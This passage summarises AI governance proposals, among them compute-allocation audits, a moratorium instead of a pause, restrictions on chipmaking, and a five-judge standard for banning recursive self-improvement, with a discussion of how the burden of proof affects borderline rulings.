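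Limiting how a company divides its computing would avoid part of this problem, because the limit would apply to research as a whole rather than to a single training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which research to make AI more capable falls from 66 per cent of a company's computing to 20 per cent. They think their basic auditing method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Even if that means 6 percentage points, auditors could easily tell a company using 20 per cent from one using 66 per cent. The auditors would still have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities, and much safety research also makes models more useful.

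Wiblin worried that if a moratorium holds every company below the same ceiling, those that were behind will catch up with the leader, and several may be ready to race when it ends. Chip factories would also keep adding computing power, which could make the race faster. Ord answered that governments could restrict chipmaking too, since a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. He also thinks a moratorium might get easier to keep over time, as investors write off their losses and people get used to it. He prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause ends automatically, while a moratorium lasts until somebody decides to lift it.

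Ord thinks a ban on recursive self-improvement could not start from a point where there is none, because companies already use AI to write the code for new AI. Any definition would leave many awkward cases. For these he suggests a vague standard applied by five judges, who would decide each suspected violation by majority vote. Courts decide what counts as "reasonable care" in much the same way. A standard like this is harder to exploit than a numerical threshold, because a company can't be sure that a technicality will save it. It works best when there are few cases, the judges are independent and they can rule before the damage is done. It works poorly when there are thousands of developers to supervise, or when AI advances greatly while the judges deliberate.

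In borderline cases, the judges' instructions can matter as much as the standard. Suppose two of five judges think a company has crossed the line, two think it hasn't, and one can't tell. If the company has to stop only when a majority finds that it has crossed, it can continue. If it can continue only when a majority finds that it hasn't crossed, it has to stop. OpenAI and Microsoft's contract used the first kind of rule, under which AGI had not arrived until a panel verified it. Either rule would have been adequate for a question of revenue. The second is safer for superintelligence, because continuing by mistake could be irreversible, while stopping by mistake would cause a delay.
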